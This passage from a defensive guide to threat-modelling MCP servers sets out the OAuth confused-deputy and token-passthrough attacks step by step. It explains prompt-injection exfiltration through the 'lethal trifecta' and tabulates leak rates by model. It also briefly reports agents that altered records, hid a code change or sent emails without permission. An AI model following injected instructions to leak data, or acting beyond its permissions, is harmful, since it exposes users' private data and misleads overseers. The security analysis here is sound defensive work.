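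In May, Mohiuddin predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would keep making this mistake. The five cases fit his prediction. JPMorgan's supports it especially well, because its developers had copied the component from an Amazon project that never fetched the caller's address. But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, so his findings don't show how common it is. The only broad figure is second-hand: the security company CloudSEK cites a BlueRock analysis that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable.

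A server that checks addresses can still be vulnerable, because the check itself can be faulty. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), published on 2 December, describes a critical request-forgery flaw in the functions that validate addresses in a server called mcp-fetch-server. OffSeq knows of no attacks that use it.

If any tool accepts an address, the inventory should list the internal services that the server's machine can contact. Mohiuddin's scanner tests for this access by making the tool fetch a harmless outside page, then a page that redirects to a restricted address, and finally the metadata service itself. He has tried the scanner only on purpose-built test servers, but the team can easily make the same three requests by hand on a server it is entitled to test.

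The host can have this problem too. During sign-in, the client fetches several addresses from the MCP server, and a hostile server can supply internal ones. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore requires developers to consider the risk when the client runs on a server.

### Shared accounts and per-user tokens

The streaming-data company Redpanda distinguishes between letting each user sign in as themselves and having all users share one service account. The choice affects what one person can get through the assistant and what an attacker can get by taking over the server.

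If the server uses a shared account, an employee who can open 20 channels in the chat application can read 120 through the assistant. The server is then a confused deputy, and the chat system can't detect the extra access because every request comes from the same account.

With per-user tokens, the same employee can read only their own 20 channels, and a prompt injection that hijacks their session is limited to those channels too. But the server now handles a token for everyone who has connected. If 60 employees have connected, an attacker who controls the server may be able to read whatever any of them can read, possibly including the directors' channels. A shared account that belongs only to the three support channels would expose much less. The inventory should therefore record how much data can be reached through a single user's session and how much through the whole server.

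### The confused deputy in MCP sign-in

Per-user sign-in creates another way for a server to lend its authority to the wrong person. It affects MCP proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to someone else's service. Model Context Protocol gives four conditions, all of which have to hold:

- The proxy uses one fixed identity with the back end's authorization server.
- The proxy lets new clients register themselves.
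- The authorization server stores a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and doesn't ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each new client.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. A user connects through the proxy in the normal way and approves access to the drive. The drive's authorization server stores its cookie, which records that this user approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a client with the proxy, gives a return address of their own, and sends the user a link that starts a sign-in.
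3. The user clicks. The browser presents the cookie, so the authorization server skips the consent screen and issues a code for the proxy.
4. The proxy exchanges that code for a drive token. It then creates its own code for the new client and sends it to the attacker's address.
5. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for an access token and calls the tools as the user.

The attacker never holds the drive token but gets everything the tools can return for that user. The second condition is easy to meet, since nearly all the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had such open registration. The fourth is the easiest for a proxy's developer to change, and the guidance requires proxies to show their own consent page before forwarding anyone to the back end.

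### Token passthrough

In token passthrough, a server accepts a token without checking that it was meant for that server, then forwards it to the back end. Suppose a company's login system issues tokens for a calendar, an MCP server and a chat system:

1. An attacker finds an employee's calendar token in a leaked log.
2. The attacker sends it to the MCP server with a tool call. The server doesn't check which service the token is for.
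3. The server forwards the token to the chat system.
4. The chat system assumes that the server has already checked the token, and returns the employee's messages.

A token for one service has now given access to another. The chat system's log may also show the wrong source for the request, which would make the theft harder to investigate.

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to verify that each token was issued for them. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token, although this helps only if the authorization server supports it. A correct server uses a separate token for the back end. An analyst can test whether the server checks who a token was issued for by sending it a valid token for a different service. If the server accepts it, a token leaked from another service could expose the data in the inventory.

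### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald's MCP server let customers connect AI assistants to mStudio, the company's control panel for websites and hosting. Anthropic's directory entry for the server, *mittwald*, lists what it could manage, including projects, databases, mail addresses, backups, SSH keys for remote login and API tokens.

*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the timeline from the incident report Mittwald published on 7 November. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October 2026. From 23 October they behaved much like an ordinary customer, registering test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October they opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off. The company counted 56 compromised customer projects.

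The attacker read session tokens, which prove to a service that someone has already logged in. No passwords leaked, but someone with a stolen session token needs neither the password nor any second login step. According to Mittwald's FAQ, each token gave access to mStudio with the customer's own rights, and so to every project the customer could open.

The three sets were far apart here. Mittwald's setup guide recommended four read-only scopes as sufficient for most uses. According to the directory entry, the connector never opened remote shells or transferred files itself. Neither limit stopped the thief from acting with the customer's full rights. This may be because the stolen session tokens were separate from the restricted tokens that customers' assistants held, but Mittwald hadn't published the cause when Cornelißen (2026) described the case in *Mittwald* on 13 November. In *Alleged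 AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, Martin (2026) also found it unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. A copy of the server's instructions on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, describes a session store that the server shares with its login component. Such a store belongs in an inventory, whether or not it was involved in this attack.

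The damage could extend beyond Mittwald, and the company advised affected customers to replace the credentials stored in their projects, including those for databases, mail accounts and outside services. Many of its customers are web agencies that manage sites for their own clients, so one agency's token could give access to data belonging to many other businesses. Cornelißen reports that Mittwald revoked all the session tokens and found no sign that anyone had published customer data. It is telling each affected customer whether the attacker retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes.

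Mittwald believes that the attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Martin notes that Mittwald gave no other evidence, and ordinary scripts are fast too. The inventory is the same whether or not the attacker used AI, because the tokens gave access to the same projects.

### Filling in the inventory table

The inventory has one row for each kind of data, including the secrets and logs on the server's machine. The fourth column shows how much of that data the task needs, how much the tools can return, and how much the server can reach. An inventory for the support team's chat server might look like this.

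| Data set | Sensitivity | Whose data | How much (needed / returned / reachable) | Who else can write into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support channels | High: complaints and order details | Customers | 3 / 3 / 3 channels | Customers, through a web form. Private and untrusted |
| Other open channels | Medium: internal plans | The company | 0 / 117 / 117 channels | All staff and 12 outside guests. Private and untrusted |
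| Private channels | Very high: salaries and legal advice | Staff and the company | 0 / 0 / 280 channels | Members of each channel, but no tool returns the text |
| Member directory | Medium: names and phone numbers | Staff and guests | 0 / 900 / 900 profiles | Each member, in their own profile. Private and untrusted |
| Log of tool results | High: copies of messages | Customers and staff | 0 / 0 / 30 days | Anyone whose messages it copies, but no tool returns the text |
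| Environment variables | Very high: the chat token and a database password | The company | 0 / 0 / 2 secrets | Administrators only |

The amounts can be rough, because the difference between 3 and 400 matters much more than that between 400 and 410. The column listing whose data it is shows whom a leak would harm and whom the company might have to notify.

The last column should name the least trusted person who can add text to the data. "Private and untrusted" marks confidential data that includes text from someone other than the user or operator and that the tools pass to the model. For example, one call to read a support channel can give the model both an attacker's instructions and other customers' complaints, so the attacker then needs only a way to get the data out.

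Some of these rows are easy to overlook. The staff directory, for example, can contain hostile text because each of the 12 guests can edit their own profile, and the model reads the profile whenever it looks up a name.

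## Listing the actions the server can take

The list of actions starts from the tool list the server returns. But a tool's name and description often leave out part of what a call does, and one tool may permit hundreds of actions.

### Getting the complete tool list

The server answers a `tools/list` request in pages if the list is long, so the analyst has to keep requesting until no page remains.

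Two people may get different lists from the same server, because the list can vary with the caller's permissions. The current Model Context Protocol specification doesn't let the list depend on the connection or on earlier requests made over that connection. The protocol's changelog presents this as a change from the previous revision, so an older server's list may still depend on them, and it is worth checking which list the real host receives.

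If administrators and ordinary staff will both use the server, the team needs a list for each group. The server may still run a tool for someone whose list doesn't include it. A tester can check this in a test account by calling an administrator-only tool by name with an ordinary user's credential.

The server now has to state how long its tool list stays fresh and whether shared gateways may cache it. If the tools differ by user but the server marks the list as public, a gateway could give one user another user's list. The analyst should fetch the list directly from the server and keep a dated copy, because new tools can appear after the team has approved the server.

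### Filling in the action table

For each tool, the table records whether it reads, creates, changes, deletes or sends data, who receives the result, whether anyone can undo it, and which inputs the model chooses freely. The support team's chat server might have these six tools, all invented:

| Tool | What it does | Who receives the result | Can anyone undo it? | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
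| `search_messages` | Reads 120 open channels | The model | Nothing to undo | Search text and channel |
| `get_profile` | Reads 900 profiles | The model | Nothing to undo | The person |
| `post_message` | Creates and sends a message | Everyone in the channel, including any outside guests | Partly: someone can delete the message, but people may have read it | Channel, text and links |
| `edit_message` | Changes the server account's own messages | Everyone in the channel | Only if someone kept the old text | The message and its new text |
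| `delete_message` | Deletes the server account's own messages | Everyone in the channel loses the message | No | The message |
| `fetch_link` | Reads a web page and sends the requested address | The model, and whoever runs the website | No | The whole address |

The morning summary needs only `search_messages`. The other five tools are available because the developer included them. Because `fetch_link` accepts any address, the data inventory also needs a row for internal services.

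The undo column needs more detail than a yes or no. If a drive keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days, the entry should give that period and name who can restore them. The analyst should also check whether a second tool can empty the bin, because using both tools makes a deletion permanent.

Reversing an action may not reverse its consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who acts on an offer before the sender withdraws it. The withdrawal works, but it doesn't undo what the supplier has already done. Whether a message can be safely withdrawn therefore depends on how soon someone might act on it.

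Repeating a call can also do harm. In another of their examples, a payment goes through but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent pays the invoice again. For tools that pay, order or send, the table should show whether an identical second call would repeat the action.

The last column comes from the tool's input schema, which may accept any text or only a few fixed values. A schema that allows three channel names is much safer than one that allows any channel, if the server enforces it. The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and a tester can check whether the server does so by sending a channel name that isn't one of the three.

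A schema can also make the client copy an input into an HTTP header, where gateways between the client and the server can read it. The specification advises developers not to do this with passwords, tokens or personal data. If a developer does so anyway, the operators of those gateways belong in the column for who receives the data.

### Tools that run queries, fetch addresses or execute commands

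The specification's examples include a tool called `execute_sql`, which takes a region and a query, and the query can be any text. SQL is the language programs use to read and change databases, so this tool's row has to cover everything the database account is allowed to do. With a read-only account, the tool can read every table the account can access, and with an owner's account it can also change records and delete whole tables, even if the team only plans to ask for sales totals.

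*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes a tool as destructive if any possible call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Classifying tools by their typical calls would miss the deletion that a misread request or a prompt injection might cause.

A tool that fetches web addresses sends data, though it can look read-only. The address can contain text, and whoever runs the website receives that text with the request. If the model has just read a customer's complaint, it could put part of the complaint into the address. The tool's row therefore needs an entry under "sends", with "anyone on the internet" as the recipient unless something restricts the addresses.

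A tool that runs operating-system commands can do whatever the server's user account can do on that machine. It may be able to read the server's credential from an environment variable and then contact the back end without using the other tools. On the support team's server, the model could then read all 400 channels that the token opens.

The host may itself supply a tool that runs commands without restriction. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog describes how researchers demonstrated data theft by combining a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a local tool for running code. Unrestricted command execution creates this danger whether it comes from an MCP server or the host, so the diagram should show it even if the server under analysis doesn't offer it.

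Some tools are narrower but still combine very different actions. A `manage_files` tool might read, move or delete a file depending on an input called `action`. The list is clearest with a separate row for each permitted value, so that readers can see that the tool can delete files. If the input accepts free text, or the analyst can't establish the permitted values, the tool needs a single row that covers the worst action it could take.

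### Notifications, previews, webhooks and automations

Suppose the recruiter's drive server has a tool that moves files between folders. Moving a file is easy to reverse, but the company has set up an automation that emails a rejection to any applicant whose CV enters the "Declined" folder. Moving a CV there by mistake sends an email that nobody can take back, and the automation doesn't appear in the tool's description or the server's code.

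Effects like this depend on how the organisation has configured the back end, so the analyst has to look there:

- The back end's administrator can list the automations, connected applications and webhooks. A webhook is a request that one system automatically sends to another when something happens, such as the arrival of a new file.
- Notification settings determine who gets an email or a phone alert. An email may contain the full text of a message and remain in the inbox after someone deletes the original.
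- Applications may fetch a linked page to build a preview, as Slack does, so posting a link can send data out even if nobody clicks it.
- Synchronised folders and backup systems may copy a new file to other machines, or delete the copies there.

The quickest test is to perform each action once in a test workspace while watching from a second user's account. The tester should wait long enough for scheduled jobs to run, since some run only hourly or overnight.

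The server's own code can have hidden effects too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool whose description mentions only weather queries. Its code also saves the city to the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had an innocent reason, such as personalised recommendations, but the table should still list the tool as writing to a profile and sending the city to another system.

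Shi and colleagues sort such undeclared effects into changes to stored data or settings, transfers of sensitive data, and heavy use of resources. Heavy resource use is easy to overlook when the main concern is stolen data. A file search that first indexes the whole disk could slow a shared machine, and a tool that calls a paid service could run up a large bill.

### What the four tool annotations mean

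The protocol has had four behavioural annotations since March 2025. Each has a default that applies if the server omits it:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the approval dialog if the answer is yes |
| `destructiveHint` | If the tool changes things, can it do more than add to them? | Yes | Show a warning |
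| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside systems or people? | Yes | Examine the results for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them treats a tool without annotations as one that may destroy data, do harm when called repeatedly and bring in outside text.

Accurate annotations can still make a tool look safer than it is. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additions, so a developer could correctly mark `post_message` as non-destructive even though it can send confidential text to outside guests. `idempotentHint` doesn't mean that a tool is harmless either. It means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, which is true of deleting a file.

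`openWorldHint` covers both reading outside content and sending data to outsiders, which are different risks. The blog post adds that "external" might mean beyond the local machine on one server and beyond the company's network on another. The action table should therefore record the actual sender or recipient.

### Whether a host can use hints it doesn't trust

A hostile server can annotate a file-deleting tool as read-only. In early discussions of these annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it knew it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification adopted a compromise in which clients distrust annotations by default, and each client decides how much weight to give them based on what it knows about the server.

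Hosmer's argument is strongest for hints that remove a safeguard. If a host skips its approval dialog because an unknown server marks a tool as read-only, an attacker who controls that server can decide whether the user gets asked. A false warning does less damage, because a server that wrongly calls its tool destructive only causes an unnecessary interruption.

Annotations are more useful when the company runs both the server and the host. The host could then approve read-only tools automatically, ask for confirmation before running destructive ones, and block tools that contact outsiders once the conversation contains private data. Even then, annotations can't stop a prompt injection or prevent a tool from sending data. A guarantee requires an enforced control, such as a network rule or a credential without the relevant permission.

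Few hosts use annotations to decide when to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues examined the default settings of 41 popular open-source hosts and kits for building agents. Only one, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex CLI, used annotations this way. Seven asked before ordinary MCP calls, one let a language model decide, and 32 had no approval step. Those 32 were all 16 kits and 16 of the 25 finished applications.

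Marking a tool as destructive changed nothing on 39 of the 41 hosts. Falsely marking a tool as read-only can matter more, because VS Code, one of the seven hosts that normally ask the user before running a tool, doesn't ask if the tool is marked read-only. AI agents traced these results from source code, and a second agent from a different vendor agreed on all 20 hosts it checked. Users can change these defaults.

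Many servers provide little information for a host to use. On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov requested the tool lists of all the remote servers in the official MCP registry, a public directory, and 4,838 servers listed 98,291 tools in total. About 74% of the tools had at least one annotation, but one publisher accounted for 45% of all the tools and had filled in every field. Among the other publishers' tools, the share was 52.8%. The servers marked only 3.1% of all tools as both able to change things and destructive.

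In a second count, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. Only 7% of the tool descriptions in that sample gave explicit security guidance. The two samples are too different to combine into one reliable rate, but by either count an analyst will often find tools with no annotations.

The team should treat annotations as claims and compare them with the action table. If a tool is listed in the table as writing data but annotated as read-only, the team should find out why and whether the host skips an approval because of the annotation.

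### Proposals for sensitivity labels

The four annotations don't indicate whether a tool returns private data. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes ideas for filling this and other gaps, including a label for tools that can send data outside the system and one for reversible actions. The reversibility label would distinguish moving a file to the bin from deleting it permanently.

The most ambitious proposal, SEP-1913, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI. (SEP stands for Specification Enhancement Proposal, the formal route for changing MCP.) It would label the results of individual calls as well as tools, and a conversation's sensitivity could rise but never fall. For example, once the support assistant had read a customer's complaint, the host could require approval for every later message to a channel with outside guests, even if the assistant had read only public pages since.

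Trial code for this proposal, kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, describes labels for health, financial and personal data, for credentials, for where data goes and for how severe the outcome of a call could be.

Another proposal, SEP-1862, addresses tools like `manage_files`, whose annotations have to describe the most dangerous action even when a call only reads files. The host would send the planned inputs to the server before the call and receive annotations for that call alone, but it would still have to trust the server's answer.

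None of these proposals is part of the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and two related proposals as drafts in April 2026. The group that discusses them can make recommendations but can't change the specification. The protocol's roadmap of 22 August leaves them out of the priority work for the next six to twelve months, and according to the roadmap, proposals outside its priorities face a longer wait and a higher bar. The annotations mentioned in the roadmap are separate labels for the audience and priority of a piece of content, and the maintainers may drop them. In late November, the protocol's index of proposals listed no tool-annotation or sensitivity-label proposal as accepted or final.

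The related WebMCP standard, which lets websites offer tools to visiting AI agents, already has one such label. According to Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack*, Chrome's guidance suggests that sites label a tool as returning untrusted content if its results include user comments or other outside text.

A team can record the same information in its own tables without waiting for the protocol to provide it. Because the information comes from the team's analysis, it doesn't depend on the accuracy of the server's own descriptions.

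### Checking the list against descriptions and source code

The analyst first compares each row of the table with the tool's name, description and input schema, looking for verbs missing from the table, optional inputs that widen an action, and vague phrases. Shi and colleagues give "process local files" as an example of a description too vague to show whether the tool searches, renames or deletes files.

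Tool descriptions are often wrong as well as vague. Shi and colleagues compared 19,200 descriptions from 2,214 servers with the code behind them and found that 9.93% didn't match. A small fraction of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches. The most common fault was overclaiming, where the description lists something the code doesn't do. This is fairly harmless for a threat model because it only makes the list of actions too long. A description that omits a deletion or an upload is much more serious.

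A language model made these judgments. Because the model tended to agree with whatever it was asked, the researchers' program asked it whether the description matched the code and, separately, whether there were any inconsistencies. If the answers conflicted, another prompt had the model weigh the reasons for each. A team can check its own server the same way, but should give the model no tools during the check, since the code and descriptions could contain a prompt injection.

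An analyst checking the source code by hand starts where the server registers each tool and follows the call through every helper function to the request that reaches the back end. Any other disk write or network connection along the way is an additional effect of the tool. The code has to be the version the team will run. If a vendor hosts the server, the team may be unable to read the code or confirm that any published code matches what the vendor runs.

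If the description doesn't match the code, the table should show what the code does. Where the analyst can't follow the code, for example because it calls an outside service, the row should list the largest plausible effect until a test rules it out.

### Running the server with planted test data

A test run can reveal effects that neither the description nor the code makes obvious. It needs a sandbox, an isolated environment in which mistakes can't affect real data:

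1. Create a test account in the back end and fill it with invented records. Put a different made-up word in each place, such as one in an open channel and another in a private channel that the tools shouldn't return.
2. Start the server in the sandbox with a test credential that has the same scopes as the real one. Record its file changes and network connections.
3. Call every tool with ordinary inputs, then with the broadest inputs it accepts, such as an empty search or a different channel.
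4. Compare the back end before and after each call. Search the results, the server's logs and caches, and the second user's inbox for the made-up words.
5. Add every unexpected effect to the table, then repeat the call to see whether it happens again.

If the word from the private channel appears in a search result, the tools return more than the data inventory lists. Encryption may hide the contents of outgoing traffic, but the connection log still shows where the server sent data. An analytics company's address in that log would be a reason to check the source code again.

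With a vendor-hosted server, the team can still plant records and watch the back end, but can't record what happens on the vendor's machine. Any run covers only the behaviour it triggers. A hostile publisher could write a server that behaves well for its first hundred calls, so a clean run is weaker evidence if the publisher is hostile.

Software can do some of this work. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) introduced a free program called mcp-sec-audit. It searches a server's code and tool descriptions for signs of risky capabilities, such as writing files or running commands, without running the server (static analysis). It also runs the server in a container, sends hostile inputs to the tools, and records file access, network connections and commands at the operating-system level (dynamic analysis).

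The researchers tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Dynamic analysis caught all nine. Their static analysis caught the two written in Python but missed the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse. Because the difference comes largely from language support, the result is a poor guide to how static and dynamic analysis compare in general.

The test included no harmless servers, so it did not measure false alarms, and a program that flagged every server would also have scored nine out of nine. Five of the seven JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. That score may reflect something those servers had in common, such as the way they start, rather than their flaws.

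The program also flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a collection of tool-poisoning attacks based on 45 real servers. The paper's 100% detection rate counts only samples with explicit signs of a risky capability. The program rated 92.3% of the samples as low risk and none as high, so a team that looked only at high ratings would have missed every attack.

These results support using mcp-sec-audit to find missing rows. If it reports that a server opens outgoing connections and the table has no tool that sends data, the analyst should find the code responsible. An empty report doesn't justify removing a row. The dynamic part needs a Linux machine and a container with extensive privileges, so it is safer to run it on a disposable virtual machine than on a developer's laptop.

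## Turning the two lists into misuse cases

A misuse case links rows of the data inventory and the action table into a short path from a cause to a harm.

### What to write down for each case

Suppose a housing association connects an assistant to its help desk, where tenants report repairs by email. One of its misuse cases might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A stranger wants the new address of a tenant who has moved |
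| Entry point | A repair request that the stranger emails to the help desk, with an instruction hidden in it |
| Tools in order | `read_ticket`, `get_tenant`, `reply_to_ticket` |
| Data | The tenant's address and phone number |
| Harm | The stranger learns where the tenant lives, and nobody can take the email back |
| How anyone would notice | The reply stays in the ticket's history, but staff rarely reread routine replies |

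The entries come from the earlier tables. For example, the data inventory shows who can write into the tickets, and the action table shows who receives a reply. If the analyst can't fill in a field, either the case can't happen or one of the tables is missing a row. Naming the tools in order lets a colleague try the path in a test account.

The last field should name a log, an alert or a person that doesn't depend on the model's own account, because the assistant may not mention what it has done. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records and hid a code change.

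### Working backwards from the harm

Twelve tools allow 1,728 sequences of three calls (12 × 12 × 12), and few of them are worth writing down. It is quicker to start from the end of each path:

1. Mark which tools return private data, which return untrusted content, which offer a way out, and which can make a harmful change.
2. Take each way out and each harmful change in turn, and write down who could be hurt.
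3. Work back to the easiest entry point and, for a way out, the most sensitive data it could carry. Write that case in full and list the weaker variants beneath it.
4. Ask whether an authorised user, a model acting on its own or a thief with the server's token could cause the same harm. Write a separate case if the team would notice or prevent it differently.
5. Go through STRIDE and MCP-38 for anything missing.

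The checklists in step 5 can add cases that involve neither a leak nor a bad change. For example, Shen and colleagues include agents trapped in loops that use up resources.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the model has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a route by which data can reach someone not entitled to it. Such routes include side effects such as link previews. The software developer Simon Willison named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

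The attacker's text enters the conversation through one tool and leads the model to fetch private data with another, then send it out with a third. Removing any of these three capabilities stops the theft. The attacker can't give the model instructions unless it reads untrusted content, and the private data stays in the conversation if no tool can send it out.

A mailbox, like the support channels in the data inventory, supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can send an email to it. Willison describes the ways data can leave as almost limitless, since a web request, a loaded image or a link the user clicks can all carry it. He gives GitHub's official MCP server as an example of a single server with the whole trifecta. It could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

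Attack success rates vary a great deal between models and tools, so the trifecta is better evidence that data theft is possible than that it would be easy, although Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" exploit it. His advice on prevention is better supported, because vendors fixed almost all of the cases he collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. Like David C, he distrusts products that claim to detect prompt injection, even if they catch 95% of attacks.

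### A matrix for a server with twelve tools

The help desk's server has these twelve tools, all invented. A dash means that the tool doesn't have the capability.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_tickets` | Tenants' names | Subject lines | – | – |
| `read_ticket` | Tenants' messages | The same messages | – | – |
| `read_attachment` | Photos and letters | The same files | – | – |
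| `get_tenant` | Addresses and rent arrears | – | – | – |
| `search_handbook` | – | – | – | – |
| `read_web_page` | – | Any website | Whoever runs the website | – |
| `reply_to_ticket` | – | – | Whoever opened the ticket | False message in the association's name |
| `book_repair` | – | – | The contractor | Needless or expensive work |
| `add_note` | – | – | – | False record |
| `set_priority` | – | – | – | Delay to an urgent repair |
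| `close_ticket` | – | – | – | Repair never happens |
| `delete_ticket` | – | – | – | Permanent loss of the record |

The matrix has three ways out and six harmful changes, so step 2 starts from nine endings.

As in the action table, a tool's name doesn't reliably show what belongs in its row. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) examines local servers where untrusted content can influence an input such as a file path, making a harmless-looking tool return files unrelated to its purpose. The host's approval prompt doesn't limit which paths the server can open. If `read_attachment` accepted any path, its "private data" cell would have to include every file the server's account can open.

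A theft path combines a source of untrusted content, a source of private data and a way out. The help desk has four, four and three of these, so there are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 paths. Some use the same tool twice, since one call to `read_ticket` can supply both the instruction and the data. Removing a single tool has these effects:

| Tool removed | Paths broken | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| `read_web_page` | 24 | 24 |
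| `list_tickets`, `read_ticket` or `read_attachment` | 21 | 27 |
| `reply_to_ticket` or `book_repair` | 16 | 32 |
| `get_tenant` | 12 | 36 |
| Any other tool | 0 | 48 |

Removing `read_web_page` closes the most paths because the tool both brings in outside text and sends data out. It is also the tool the assistant needs least. The 24 remaining paths all end in a reply or a booking, so the team would also have to restrict those two tools to close every path. Closing the paths at their start instead would mean giving up the tickets, which would leave the assistant with no purpose.

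The count is only a rough guide because it treats all paths as equal. A booking sends data only to a contractor, so a stranger would also need a contractor's help. One wrong cell can also change the result. If tenants can read staff notes in an online portal, `add_note` is a fourth way out and there are 64 paths. Removing either `read_web_page` or `read_ticket` would then leave 36.

### How often one server has all three

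*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers for the three capabilities. It assumes the attacker is an outside author who can't touch the host, the model or any server but has an address for receiving the stolen data.

The researchers collected servers from three directories, keeping only those that could be launched directly with a short command. A language model classified each tool from its description and inputs, and three reviewers checked the results. They flagged 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The researchers then ran tools in a real host, using planted test data where they could, and checked the chat logs. They confirmed that 1,062 were risky, or 8.7% of all the tools.

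Of the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, with some tools counted more than once. The paper reports that 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one such tool, although its breakdown adds up to 368. Only 2 servers had all three capabilities.

The true number is almost certainly higher. About 30% of the servers needed access tokens that were hard to obtain, for example because the service required a credit card or a company account. Others depended on databases or desktop applications that were impractical to set up at scale. Servers like these often connect to private business data. The 4,604 tools that were flagged but not confirmed are therefore not necessarily harmless. Servers that exist only on a vendor's own platform were also excluded.

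Even among the servers that ran, 2 looks too low, because at least three have all three capabilities. The paper uses the same Gmail server to bring in hostile text in one experiment and to send stolen data in another, and the mail on that server is private. The Microsoft 365 server in another experiment also has all three capabilities, as does any server with `execute-command`, a tool the paper counts under all three.

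To see whether the capabilities led to real leaks, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of popular tools. They paired tools at random across servers for nine chains and took the tenth from one server. They ran each chain ten times in the code editor Cursor, set to run tool calls automatically. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials leaked, and three chains produced 21 of those leaks.

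The chain inside a single server used Microsoft 365. In 3 of 10 trials, the model read an email containing the attacker's text, listed older messages and sent them out. The chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a planning tool and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think the model is less likely to follow a path between such unrelated tools.

They also tested one chain, from a web page through a local file to an email, with several models and hosts. They tried three styles of hostile instruction, five times each. Adding up the paper's results by model gives:

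| Model | Trials that leaked |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| Cursor's automatic model choice | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the model and that each model behaves similarly across hosts. GPT-4.1 is an exception, leaking in 9 of 15 trials in Codex but only 3 of 60 across the other four hosts, so a team can't assume that results from one host apply to another.

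The two zeros are encouraging, but they cover only three instructions and one chain. Even for those, 75 trials without a leak are consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 4%, if the trials were independent. A determined attacker would also adapt the wording to the model. All seven entries predate the current models, so these percentages shouldn't be used as the likelihood of a misuse case.

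Automatic execution made the attacks easier, since a person asked to approve each call might have stopped some of them. But the paper cites usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones let the agent run with full automatic approval.

### Changes, messages and users who overreach

The trifecta covers only theft. To cause a harmful change, an attacker needs just untrusted content and a tool that can make the change. A tenant could plant text in a ticket that leads the model to mark the tenant's own repair as an emergency or to close a neighbour's request. Neither attack sends data out, so neither is among the 48 theft paths.

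Some changes let the attack continue in later conversations. On the help desk, `read_ticket` also returns staff notes. If a hostile ticket leads the model to copy an instruction into a note on another ticket, the instruction can affect a different employee's conversation days later, where it would appear to come from a colleague.

Zhao and colleagues describe a more serious version, which they leave for future work. Text in a shared chat channel leads the model to change a startup file on the user's computer, and the attacker's code then runs every time the user opens a terminal. If the model has a tool for running commands, the same text could immediately give the attacker remote control of the machine.

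Messages sent in the user's name should have their own misuse case, because recipients have reason to believe them. An attacker could send a false reply from the help desk telling tenants to pay their rent into a different account. The tenants would lose money even though the attacker had stolen no data from the association. A model can also send unauthorized messages without an attacker's involvement. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sent emails without permission in tests that Anthropic described in February 2026.

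An authorised user can misuse the server without prompt injection, most simply through a shared account. A repairs clerk who can't open rent records could ask the assistant who is behind on rent. The answer from `get_tenant` appears on the clerk's screen, so the clerk needs no separate way to extract the data. An approval dialog doesn't help, because the clerk approves the call. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a framework for assessing risks in server code, treats every client as an untrusted requester. That assumption suits this case because it leads the analyst to ask what the server itself would refuse.

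Overreach is possible even when the user is allowed to see all the data involved. MCP-38 includes cases where agents infer private facts from sources that are harmless on their own. The help desk has no field for disability, but a clerk could ask for every tenant who has requested a ramp or grab rails and get a fairly accurate list of disabled tenants. Someone could compile that list by hand, but the assistant makes it much quicker.

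### A model that goes beyond its instructions

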